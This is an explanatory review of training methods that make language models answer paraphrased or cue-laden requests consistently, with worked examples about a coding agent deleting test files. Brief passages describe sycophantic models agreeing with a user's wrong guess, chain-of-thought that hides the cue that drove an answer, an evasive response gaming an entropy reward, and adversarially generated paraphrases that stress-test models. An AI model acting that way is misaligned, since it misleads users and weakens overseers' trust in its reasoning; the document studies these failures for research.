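Flip-Flop Consistency trains a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a request, using the answer it already gives under most wordings as the target. The method therefore needs no answer key. Hejabi and colleagues published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a large conference on language processing. The training improved both agreement across wordings and correctness on most of their datasets. Where the majority answer was usually wrong, the model became more consistent but not more accurate.

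### Swarm distillation

An earlier method, swarm distillation, doesn't favour any particular answer. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, had a model answer a question under one wording and then trained it to give that answer under another. They paired the wordings at random, so each wording supplied targets for the others and was also trained on theirs. The method minimises

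L = −E[ log p_θ(ŷ | x⁽ʲ⁾) ]

where x⁽ʲ⁾ is the question in wording j, ŷ is an answer drawn from the model's own probabilities under wording i, and E averages over questions, pairs of wordings and drawn answers.

Hejabi and colleagues prove that this pulls every wording toward the average of all the wordings' probabilities. Suppose that seven of ten wordings of "tidy up the tests folder" give reorganising a probability of 0.9, and the other three give it 0.4. The average is 0.75, so training raises the probability for the three wordings and lowers it for the seven. The agent would then be more likely to delete files under the seven wordings that used to be fairly safe.

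A model can also satisfy this objective by giving the same answer to every question, a failure known as collapse. Zhou and colleagues used two safeguards. They froze the original model and trained only a small add-on, using a technique called LoRA. They also chose when to stop by a measure called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ)

P̄ is agreement averaged over all questions. P̄ₑ is the agreement we would expect if the answer to each wording were drawn at random from the model's overall mix of answers. If a model answers yes half the time and its answers agree across wordings 85% of the time, kappa is 0.70. If it answers yes 95% of the time and its answers agree 91% of the time, kappa is only about 0.05, because chance would produce 90.5% agreement.

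Without the safeguards, accuracy on one dataset fell from 46.4% to 8.9%. Swarm distillation with the safeguards raised the accuracy of T0-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points. These figures are for predictions combined across all wordings of a question. Training took only one to three hours on a single graphics processor.

On WSC, a dataset that tests what pronouns refer to, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3% while kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.46. Zhou and colleagues found that the model had outperformed the original partway through training, but they needed the correct answers to see this. Kappa can detect a model that gives the same answer to every question, but not one whose answers vary between questions, stay the same across wordings, and are wrong.

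#### Swarm distillation on open-ended requests

All of these datasets have fixed answer options. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tried swarm distillation on open-ended requests, such as writing a story about a given character. They prepared ten paraphrases of each request and had GPT-4 Turbo estimate how likely each response was to be better than its own response.

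| Llama-2-70B-chat | Average score | Score on the worst wording | Spread across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.18 | 9.38 | 15.61 |
| Swarm distillation | 26.44 | 7.99 | 14.83 |
| Model rewrites each prompt first | 15.65 | 1.02 | 17.33 |
| Combining all paraphrases | 31.36 | 31.36 | None |

Swarm distillation narrowed the spread slightly but lowered the average, and the averages of two smaller Llama-2 models fell too. Cao and colleagues suggest that the model was overfitting to its own outputs, some of which were poor. Letting the model rewrite the prompt hurt performance far more, which is further evidence that a weak model can't reliably restate a request well.

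The last row of the table shows the results of averaging the model's predictions over all the paraphrases at each token. Every wording then gets the same response, so the worst score equals the average. This multiplies the computation for every request, and it didn't always help. The 13-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 23.97 to 17.26.

### How Flip-Flop Consistency works

Hejabi and colleagues kept the idea of training wordings toward one another but gave them a better target than the overall average. For each training question, the method has four steps:

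1. The model answers the question under every wording. It scores each answer option by the average log-probability of the option's tokens, and the option with the highest score is its answer.
2. If more than half of the wordings give the same answer, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, the method skips the question.
3. Training raises the probability of the pseudo-label under every wording, including those that gave a different answer.
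4. Training also pulls the dissenting and unsure wordings toward the wordings that chose the majority answer most confidently.

The third step uses a loss that Hejabi and colleagues call consensus cross-entropy:

L_CCE = λ · (1/V) Σᵥ −log p_θ(c* | x⁽ᵛ⁾)

c* is the pseudo-label, V is the number of wordings, and λ sets the weight of this loss. In the tests folder example, c* is "reorganise". A wording that gives it a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.4 adds 0.92. With λ at 1, the loss averaged over the ten wordings is 0.35, and it reaches zero only when every wording gives "reorganise" a probability of 1. Swarm distillation would instead pull all ten probabilities toward 0.75.

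For the fourth step, the method measures confidence by how far the majority answer's score exceeds that of the next best option. The most confident wordings form a group T, which has at most two to seven members depending on the dataset. All the others go into a second group, S. With a limit of three, the tests folder request would have three "reorganise" wordings in T. The other four would be in S, along with the three that lead to deletion. The second loss is

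L_flip = w · (1/|S|) Σₛ KL(qₛ ‖ q̄_T)

where qₛ is the set of token probabilities under wording s and q̄_T is the average over the confident group.

KL stands for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and large when the first gives a high probability to something that has a very low probability in the second. Suppose there are only two possible outputs and the confident group gives reorganising a probability of 0.9. A wording that gives it 0.8 has a divergence of 0.04 from the group, while one that gives it 0.4 has a divergence of 0.75. The second wording therefore contributes much more to the loss. The weight w also grows with the gap between the two groups.

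A smaller term trains the model to give similar output distributions across the wordings it answers confidently. This term is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average KL divergence of each wording's distribution from the group's mean. If the model already gives the majority answer confidently for every wording, the method applies this term to all of them and drops L_flip.

### Results on eleven datasets

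Hejabi and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the same 11 datasets Zhou and colleagues used. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each dataset, on between 194 and 10,000 questions, and tested it on other questions. Training took between 3 and 23 hours per dataset. The table shows the average change for Qwen in points.

| Training method | Agreement | Mean F1 | Spread of F1 across wordings |
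|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Consensus cross-entropy alone | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

Agreement rose from about 67% to 78%, and mean F1 from about 48 to 56. For Llama, agreement rose by 14.21 points and mean F1 by 7.98. The standard deviation of F1 across wordings fell by 2.98, which means that the choice of wording mattered less.

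Nearly all of the improvement comes from training on the majority answer. The extra losses in the fourth step raised F1 by 0.58 points but did not improve agreement. Hejabi and colleagues give one result per dataset, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. A developer who wanted a simpler method could probably leave out the fourth step.

The gains were also uneven, with just over half of the total F1 gain coming from two datasets. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, F1 rose from 35.43 to 70.28. On the first part of ANLI, where it judges whether one text follows from another, F1 rose from 39.23 to 58.43.

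The HellaSwag result is surprising because the original model's majority answers were poor. Only 67.7% of the validation questions had a strict majority answer, and those pseudo-labels had an F1 of 37.83. The trained model was therefore much better than the labels it started from. The wrong labels may have been spread across the three incorrect options, while the correct ones reinforced a common pattern. The majority answers may also have improved during training. Hejabi and colleagues don't test either explanation.

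They call the method unsupervised because the losses don't use correct answers. But they kept the saved version of the model with the highest F1 on validation questions, which requires an answer key. They also set the method's parameters by hand for each dataset. Zhou and colleagues had used kappa to avoid needing an answer key. Someone without one might get worse results than those in the table.

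### New datasets and new wordings

A developer can't train separately for every kind of request, so it matters whether the effect carries over to datasets the model wasn't trained on. Hejabi and colleagues tested eight Qwen models, each trained on a different dataset, on the other ten datasets, which gives 80 pairs of training and test datasets. Mean F1 rose in 74 pairs, by an average of 7.61 points, and agreement rose in 64, by an average of 7.49 points. The spread fell in 66 pairs, by an average of 2.94 points.

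These averages leave out the three datasets where training had worked badly, so they show what happens after successful training. The same eight models gained about 12.5 points of F1 on test questions from their own datasets, so more than half of that gain seems to carry over, even between quite different tasks. The model trained on COPA, which asks for the likely cause or effect of an event, had only 300 training questions, but its F1 on the other datasets rose by 11.84 points on average. Some of this may be a general improvement at answering questions with fixed options, since all the datasets use that format.

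The researchers also tested the model on wordings left out of training. For RTE, another dataset about whether one text follows from another, they trained on five wordings and tested on the other five. For the three parts of ANLI, they trained on five or ten wordings and tested on five more. Agreement and F1 generally improved on the new wordings, usually by more when there were more training wordings, although the third part of ANLI got slightly worse with ten. This is good evidence that the model learned more than a fixed list of phrasings. But people wrote all of these wordings as templates for the same few tasks, and users' own phrasings are likely to vary more.

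#### Whether different answers stay distinct

To check that higher agreement didn't come from collapse, Hejabi and colleagues looked at Qwen's internal state just before it answers. After training, the states for different wordings of the same question were more alike on 10 of the 11 datasets. They then measured how close the states were for questions with the same correct answer, and how far apart the groups with different correct answers were.

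On RTE, the average distance within a group fell from 0.022 to 0.018, while the distance between groups rose from 0.028 to 0.032. Both distances moved in the same directions on the three parts of ANLI, though the distance between groups grew by only about 0.001. So on these four datasets, training reduced the variation due to wording and kept the differences that matter for the answer.

The check is less informative for multiple-choice datasets, where the correct label may be only a position, such as "option B". On WiC, the word-sense dataset, the distance between the two groups was 0.002 both before and after training, so the model had hardly any distinction to preserve.

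### When the majority answer is wrong

The quality of the pseudo-labels explains much of the difference between the datasets. This table shows five of the datasets for Qwen. The two pseudo-label columns describe the original model's answers to the validation questions.

| Dataset | Questions with a strict majority | F1 of pseudo-labels | Agreement before and after | Mean F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
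| StoryCloze | 100.0% | 89.18 | 85.24 → 97.32 | 85.35 → 96.32 |
| RTE | 97.0% | 83.10 | 85.08 → 93.40 | 77.90 → 81.55 |
| CB | 78.6% | 35.82 | 46.73 → 50.26 | 31.70 → 31.81 |
| WSC | 91.6% | 38.71 | 74.29 → 75.23 | 42.39 → 41.68 |
| WiC | 99.6% | 1.20 | 85.00 → 87.01 | 11.45 → 9.99 |

WiC shows the problem most clearly. The model had a strict majority on almost every question, so the method skipped almost none. But an F1 of 1.20 on a yes-or-no task suggests that the majority answer was almost always "no". F1 across wordings had a mean of 11.45 and a standard deviation of 17.53, so some wordings must have done much better than others. The majority outvoted those better wordings, and training then pushed them toward the worse wordings' answer.

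On WSC, Qwen's agreement also rose and its F1 fell, but both changes were below one point on a test of 95 questions. The Qwen results alone would be weak evidence of harm. The harm is clearer for Llama on WiC, where agreement rose from 59.48 to 65.07 and F1 fell from 35.36 to 29.80. On WSC, however, Llama's agreement rose from 52.26 to 88.80 and its F1 rose from 44.74 to 54.58. So whether majority training works on a dataset depends on the model as well as the questions.

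#### More votes don't fix a wrong majority

We might hope to avoid such failures by collecting more votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why this doesn't work. They consider a question with two possible answers that a model answers m times independently. If each answer is correct with a probability of more than one half, the majority becomes more reliable as m grows. If the probability is below one half by an amount g, the chance that the majority is wrong is at least

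1 − e^(−2mg²)

For a model that is right 40% of the time, g is 0.1, and the majority is wrong at least 72% of the time with 64 answers and at least 98% of the time with 200. Extra votes make the wrong majority larger, so it looks more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers generally can't detect this kind of error without information from outside the model. Their calculation is for repeated answers to one wording, and different wordings aren't independent samples, but the same basic problem appears in the near-unanimous WiC labels.

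A majority answer that starts out correct can also become wrong during training. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual mathematics problems while models trained on their own majority answers. They, too, took each majority from repeated answers to one wording. By their count, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while models learned to solve only 0.7% of problems that were previously unsolved. Accuracy rarely recovered on the problems where it fell.

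On the problems in one test set that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer initially won the vote about 58% of the time. By the last third of training, it almost never won. Average accuracy on the full set still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the damage. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the problems in that set.

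One remedy is to bring in outside evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second model turn each solution into a short program and run it. Solutions that matched the program's result counted for more in the vote. A small mathematics model trained this way scored 20.8% on a set of competition problems, compared with 15.8% under ordinary majority training. But no program can check what a programmer meant by "tidy up", so the outside evidence would have to come from users.

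### The tests folder and the one-half condition

Flip-Flop Consistency is a classification method, and Hejabi and colleagues did not test it on open requests like those given to a coding agent. They list open-ended generation as future work. The method counts votes, so a developer who used it on a coding agent would first have to decide which of the agent's many possible actions reflect the same reading of the request, for example by checking whether the agent deletes any files.

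Take again the split of seven wordings that lead to reorganising and three that lead to deletion. Let p be the share of users who want the files reorganised. Assume for now that users choose among the ten wordings at random, whichever result they want. Before training, the agent does what the user wants with probability

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

After successful training, the model always reorganises, so it is right with probability p. Training therefore changes its probability of being right by 0.3(2p − 1), which is positive only when p is greater than one half.

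| Users who want the files reorganised | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 90% |
| 60% | 54% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% | 30% |

Agreement rises from 0.53 to 1 in every row, so it can't tell the developer which row applies.

The size of the majority doesn't change this condition. If a share m of the wordings leads to the majority reading, training changes accuracy by (1 − m)(2p − 1). With a nine-to-one split, the threshold is still one half, but accuracy changes less than it would with a closer split. A large majority reflects what the model usually does and isn't direct evidence of what users want. The model's usual reading should often match what users want, since models learn from how people use language, but WiC shows that the two can differ.

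The calculation also treats each request separately. The HellaSwag result suggests that a model can learn from other questions and become more accurate than its first majority answers, although each HellaSwag question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the user.

The assumption about wording also matters, because people who want files deleted may tend to write "clean up" while people who want them reorganised may tend to write "tidy up". In the extreme case, every user picks a wording that the agent already reads correctly. The agent is then right 100% of the time before training but only p of the time afterwards, because training teaches it to ignore a real difference in meaning. So the developer has to be sure that the wordings are true paraphrases before training on them.

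Training can cause more harm even when it improves accuracy. If the example is reversed so that seven wordings lead to deletion, and 60% of users want deletion, training raises accuracy from 54% to 60%. But the share of users who lose files they wanted to keep rises from 28% to 40%, because the agent now deletes files for everyone. The majority vote treats an unwanted deletion and an unwanted reorganisation as equal mistakes, although the programmer can easily undo only the reorganisation.

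## Rewarding a model for giving the same answer to paraphrases

Flip-Flop Consistency counts how many wordings lead to each answer, which works when the answers come from a fixed list. Two summaries or two pieces of advice rarely match word for word, so counting is of little use for free text. Researchers can instead give each response a score, called a *reward*, and train the model to write responses that score higher. If the reward measures only how similar the responses are, the training won't favour correct ones.

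### Consistency alignment

An early method of this kind kept correctness in the reward. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, trained four open models in two stages on 700 language tasks. In the first stage, a language model paraphrased the instruction for each task, and the researchers fine-tuned on these paraphrases with the original inputs and answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each input under ten wordings of the instruction and then graded its own responses:

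- 0 for the wrong type of answer, such as repeating a number when the task asks what the number refers to
- 1 for the right type of answer with the wrong content
- 2 for a correct answer

For each pair with one response graded 2 and one graded lower, training reduces the loss

L = max(0, log p(worse) − log p(better))

where p is the probability the model gives to a response. The loss reaches zero once the better response is at least as probable as the worse one. A second term trains the model to reproduce its highest-graded response.

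Responses become more alike under this reward because they all move toward the correct answer, not because the reward includes a term for agreement. Zhao and colleagues point out that the method needs no human preference data or separate reward model. It does need reference answers, which the model sees while it grades.

They report two measures of consistency. The *consistency rate* is the share of response pairs that GPT-4 judges to be the same, rather than the share that match exactly. The *maximum consistency rate* is the share of responses in the largest matching group. If seven wordings of the tests folder request lead to "reorganise" and three lead to "delete", the consistency rate is 0.53 and the maximum consistency rate is 0.70.

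The table shows the consistency rate on 56 tasks that were not in the training set.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The two stages improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 0.04 to 0.12. The maximum consistency rate also rose for all four models. Answer quality improved too, but mostly through ordinary fine-tuning. Vicuna-13B's score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.16 to 0.39 with ordinary fine-tuning, then to 0.40 after the first stage and 0.42 after the second.

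The second stage depends on good grading. When the original Vicuna-13B graded answers instead of the fine-tuned version, the overlap score ended at 0.39, slightly lower than without the second stage. With the size of the training set fixed, training on ten wordings per task worked better than training on one, but 20 or 30 worked less well because they left fewer examples for each task.

### Comparing responses within a group

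In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) wanted a model to give equally informative advice about jobs and investments whatever the user's gender. They used no answer key, arguing that such advice has no single correct answer to check against.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a training algorithm originally developed for mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of responses, each response gets a reward R, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

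A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

The result, A, is called the *advantage*. Four responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 have advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely. The algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

A response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. A poor response gets a positive advantage if the others have lower rewards, and the model learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward.

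GRPO usually compares several responses to one prompt. Here, the group covers responses to two versions of a question, one from a male user and one from a female user. For example, both versions ask which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, but one adds "I am a boy" and the other "I am a girl". The training settings list three responses to each version, although another passage in the paper gives four per group.

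#### What the reward measures

The reward uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Basu applied to stored plans. Here it describes the text of a response r:

H(r) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the response made up by symbol v. Entropy is high when a response uses many different symbols about equally often, and low when it keeps repeating a few. Prabhune and colleagues treat it as a measure of how informative the response is. The full reward is

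R = α · H_norm + β · F_norm, with α + β = 1

H_norm is the entropy rescaled so that the lowest value in the group or batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. F_norm measures stability. It takes the gap in entropy between the responses to the male and female versions, divides it by the largest gap, and subtracts the result from 1. Equal entropies give an F_norm of 1.

Neither term measures whether an answer is correct, or even whether the two responses recommend the same thing. Entropy depends only on how often each symbol occurs, so two responses can use the same words in a different order to say opposite things and still have an F_norm of 1.

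Suppose a programmer asks, in two wordings, which tests to delete, and the right answer is the login tests. The table shows four pairs of responses. I calculated entropy over words, in bits, and weighted the two terms equally.

| Response to the first wording | Response to the second wording | Entropy of each | H_norm | F_norm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That depends on how you use your tests | That depends on how you use your tests | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
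| Keep the payment tests and delete the login tests | Delete the payment tests and keep the login tests | 2.73 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Delete the login tests | Delete the login tests | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Delete the payment tests | Delete the payment tests | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The evasive answer gets the full reward. The contradictory pair gets the second-highest, although one of its two responses would destroy the payment tests. The short correct answer in the third row gets the same reward as the wrong answer below it. Both rewards are below the group's average of 0.72, so GRPO would make the correct answer less likely.

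Real responses are much longer, and the penalty for moving away from the original model would slow this kind of drift. Prabhune and colleagues include the entropy term to prevent uniformly short responses. The term discourages very repetitive text, but a long evasive answer can use as many different words as a helpful one.

The stability score can influence training only if it differs between responses in a group, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. The paper's formula for F_norm averages the gap over a set of questions. If every response in a group received that same average, the subtraction would cancel it.

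#### Results for male and female users

The questions came from a set of 870, based on more than 400 real questions from sites such as Reddit and Quora. Prabhune and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, for 250 steps on the questions about jobs and investments, and tested it on other questions.

| Questions | Model | Mean entropy, male version | Mean entropy, female version | p-value |
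|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Original | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs | Trained | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments | Original | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments | Trained | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

The gaps narrowed, as intended. But neither average difference is significant at the usual 5% level, although Prabhune and colleagues call the original model's differences significant. They also compared the two versions of each of 51 questions. The difference was significant at the 5% level on three questions before training and two afterwards, about what chance alone would produce. So by this measure there was little inconsistency to remove.

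The results also don't show whether men and women received the same advice. Finding out would require comparing the jobs and investments the model recommended. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may miss aspects of consistency that users care about.

#### Rewards for similar content and correct answers

In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare the responses themselves. They study systems that retrieve documents before answering, so rewording a question can also change which documents the system finds. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, paraphrases shared about a third of their retrieved documents. A judge model scored the consistency of Llama-3.1-8B's answers at 77.8 out of 100, and at 88.5 when every paraphrase came with the same documents.

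Their reward for a response is its average similarity to the responses that the model wrote for the other paraphrases. When the correct answer is known, they add a second term:

R = α · similarity + γ · accuracy

In the invented example, if the entropy reward included an extra point for accuracy, every correct response would score at least 1.50, while the evasive one would stay at 1.00. This is a much better reward for questions with known answers. Hamman and colleagues leave out the accuracy term for long, open-ended answers. Their similarity score measures overlap in words and phrases, so the contradictory pair in the table would probably still score fairly well.

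Hamman and colleagues report that training improved consistency on six sets of questions and preserved or improved accuracy. Comparing the responses adds computation. With five paraphrases and six responses to each, the method has to compare each of the 30 responses with the 24 responses to the other paraphrases, which makes 720 comparisons for a single question. They reduce this number by comparing each response with a random sample of the others.

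### Building and checking the paraphrases

Like Flip-Flop Consistency, these methods need paraphrases that preserve the request's meaning. One that changes the meaning trains the model to ignore that change. An accuracy term makes this worse when the answer key was written for the original wording, because a correct response to the faulty paraphrase counts as wrong.

Language models write most of the paraphrases. Zhao and colleagues checked three models and found that 93% to 95% of their paraphrases were accurate. The more paraphrases each request has, the more likely it is that at least one is faulty. If 5% of paraphrases are faulty and the errors are independent, about 40% of sets of ten contain at least one faulty paraphrase. If 7% are faulty, more than half of the sets do.

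A safe paraphrase may also be too similar to the original to teach the model anything. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to paraphrase factual questions so that the meaning stays the same but another model answers incorrectly. They started with about 7,000 questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, and used GRPO in two stages.

In the first stage, a paraphrase earned one point if DeepSeek-V3 judged that it had the same meaning as the original, and nothing otherwise. A paraphrase that kept the meaning could earn up to about one more point for differing from the others in its group. The second stage added one or two points when Qwen2.5-3B's answer no longer fully matched the correct one, and cut the reward to zero when it still did. Training took about 28 hours on eight GPUs.

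#### How reliable the filter is

The filter depends on DeepSeek-V3's judgement, so Yu and colleagues compared that judgement with those of two other models and human annotators. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of the paraphrases. The other two models accepted 83.7% and 85.8%, and the annotators accepted 83.0% in a sample based on 100 questions.

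These rates are close, but the judges may not have accepted the same paraphrases. If the human sample is representative, at least 5% of the paraphrases that passed the filter would fail a human check. Some of the paraphrases that cause errors are probably faulty too, because changing the meaning slightly is an easy way to change the answer, and the training rewarded any such change that DeepSeek-V3 failed to detect.

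The paraphrases are also deliberately awkward. The instructions suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which few users would put in a simple factual question.

With one of these paraphrases, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly answered 45.5% of the TruthfulQA questions it had previously answered correctly. With five, at least one paraphrase led to a wrong answer on 85.8% of the questions. The rates for GPT-5, the most accurate model tested, were 6.2% and 14.6%. Training the generator had only a limited advantage over using a larger model. When Yu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to write the paraphrases without special training, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 50.8% of questions with one paraphrase and 84.5% with five.

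#### Requiring every paraphrase to be answered correctly

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-8B, on the difficult paraphrases with the correct answers from the dataset. This was ordinary fine-tuning with an answer key, without a reward for consistency. For testing, they generated eight new paraphrases of each question, kept those that passed the filter, and used three measures:

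- *paraphrase accuracy*, the share of individual paraphrases answered correctly
- *robust accuracy*, the share of questions for which every paraphrase was answered correctly
- *any accuracy*, the share of questions for which at least one was

The table gives the results for two sets of factual questions, with paraphrases from the trained generator.

| Questions | Measure | Before fine-tuning | After |
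|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Paraphrase accuracy | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| SimpleQuestions | Robust accuracy | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| SimpleQuestions | Any accuracy | 38.3% | 35.4% |
| PopQA | Paraphrase accuracy | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| PopQA | Robust accuracy | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| PopQA | Any accuracy | 24.3% | 23.0% |

Robust accuracy is a good measure for this problem because it requires answers to be both correct and unaffected by wording. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero, and so does one that gets each question right in most wordings but never in all of them.

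On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions that the model got right in some wordings but not others fell from 32.3% to 18.5%. Most of that drop came from questions that the model now got right in every wording. But the share that it got wrong in every wording rose from 61.7% to 64.6%, even though the training used correct answers. The model didn't necessarily lose knowledge, since some of its earlier correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

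The improvement carried over to PopQA, which Yu and colleagues had not used for training, and to paraphrases by three other models. This suggests that Qwen3-8B did more than learn the style of the model that generated its training paraphrases. But Yu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, not with a version fine-tuned on the original questions, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer this type of question, whatever the wording.

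#### Changing internal states without writing paraphrases

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) introduces Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, a method that uses no written paraphrases. It changes the model's internal state for a request, then trains the model to give the desired response despite the change. For each request, it looks for the largest change that keeps the model's loss on that response within a set limit. The limit is meant to preserve the request's meaning, but it does so only indirectly. A low loss shows that the desired response is still likely, but the altered state may not correspond to any sentence a user might write.

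The tests of Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing used requests with ten paraphrases each and measured how often a judge preferred the model's response to GPT-4's. On the worst wording of each request, the method raised this rate by about 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, but the rate remained very low, at 1.99% for Llama-3-8B, 1.59% for Mistral-7B and 4.01% for Llama-2-13B. Swarm distillation had a higher rate on the worst wordings with Llama-3-8B (3.09%), but it lowered the average across wordings, which Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing did not.

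Fu and Barez also had the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B rewrite each request before answering. Its average rate fell from 15.39% to 6.74%, much like the drop Cao and colleagues found with Llama-2. For weak models, training looks better than having the model rewrite the request, even when the gains from training are modest.

### Training on cases that should differ

A reward for matching responses gives the model no examples of requests that need different responses. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) train on requests that need the same response and requests that need different ones. They start with an instruction, an input and the correct output, such as "Is this sentence grammatical?", a sentence and "yes". The matching case paraphrases the instruction and keeps the same sentence and output. The contrasting case keeps the original instruction but uses a different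 sentence whose answer is "no".

Training pulls the model's internal states for the matching cases together and pushes those for the contrasting cases apart:

L = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ)) )

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the states for the original and its paraphrase, sⱼ⁻ is the similarity to contrasting case j, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between these similarities. Yan and colleagues set τ to 0.05. With one contrasting case, similarities of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to the contrasting case give a loss of 0.13. If all three states become identical, the loss rises to 0.69. The loss therefore discourages collapse, which swarm distillation needed separate safeguards to prevent. Training also includes ordinary fine-tuning on the correct outputs.

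Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early open model, with the contrastive loss and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the same data without it. They tested both on tasks from training but with new instructions, some of which contained misspellings, replaced words or random characters. They reported an average accuracy gain of 2.5 points. The gain was largest for replaced words, at 4.4 points, and smallest for paraphrases, at 1.5, although paraphrases were the only kind of variation used in training.

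| Task | Accuracy without contrastive loss | Accuracy with it | Spread across instructions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 62.0% | 68.4% | 9.2 → 3.9 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 63.0% | 68.5% | 11.0 → 5.9 |
| Deciding whether one text follows from another | 64.4% | 66.1% | 3.7 → 3.5 |
| Judging sentiment | 89.0% | 90.4% | 4.1 → 3.1 |

The contrasting cases change the input but keep the instruction the same. They teach the model that different inputs can need different answers, but not that similar instructions can mean different things. Yan and colleagues also tried contrasting cases from entirely different tasks, which helped little because the model could already tell those apart.

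For a coding agent, useful contrasting requests would be much closer in wording. "Tidy up the tests folder" and "clear out the tests folder" differ by two words, but the agent should keep the files under the first request and may delete them under the second. A filter like the one in Hallucination-R1 rejects paraphrases that change the meaning, and those rejects could serve as contrasting cases. Someone would still have to decide what each one means, and two programmers might well disagree about "clean up the tests folder".

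## Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues in the prompt

Paraphrase training treats every wording of a request as equal, so it needs a majority vote, a reward or an answer key to choose a target. Another kind of consistency training compares a clean prompt with a wrapped prompt, which contains the same request plus a cue, such as the user's guess at the answer. The developer decides in advance that the cue should make no difference, so the model's own answer to the clean prompt becomes the target for the wrapped one.

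Suppose a user asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, and it correctly answers 12, the largest whole number that divides both. Another user asks the same question but adds, "I think it's 6." Six also divides both numbers, so the guess is plausible, and a sycophantic model may agree. Training teaches the model to answer 12 in both cases.

Unlike System 2 Attention, this approach doesn't have to rewrite each prompt. But it depends on the quality of its pseudo-labels, as majority training does. If the model had answered 4 to the clean prompt, training would teach it to answer 4 to the wrapped one too.

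### Reusing the model's clean answers

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method with three steps:

1. The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers save the whole response, including any reasoning.
2. They add a cue to the prompt that points towards one of the answer options.
3. They fine-tune the model to produce the saved response when it receives the wrapped prompt.

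If x⁺ is the wrapped prompt and y* is the saved response, training reduces

L = −log p_θ(y* | x⁺)

In the example, y* might be "84 = 2 × 36 + 12, and 36 = 3 × 12, so the answer is 12." The model then learns to reproduce the calculation as well as the answer. This matters because a model that follows a cue often writes reasoning to justify the suggested answer. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses in which a model had followed a cue, and for most kinds of cue the reasoning never mentioned it.

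The training cues pointed to a random option, so the user's guess was sometimes correct. If the guesses had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

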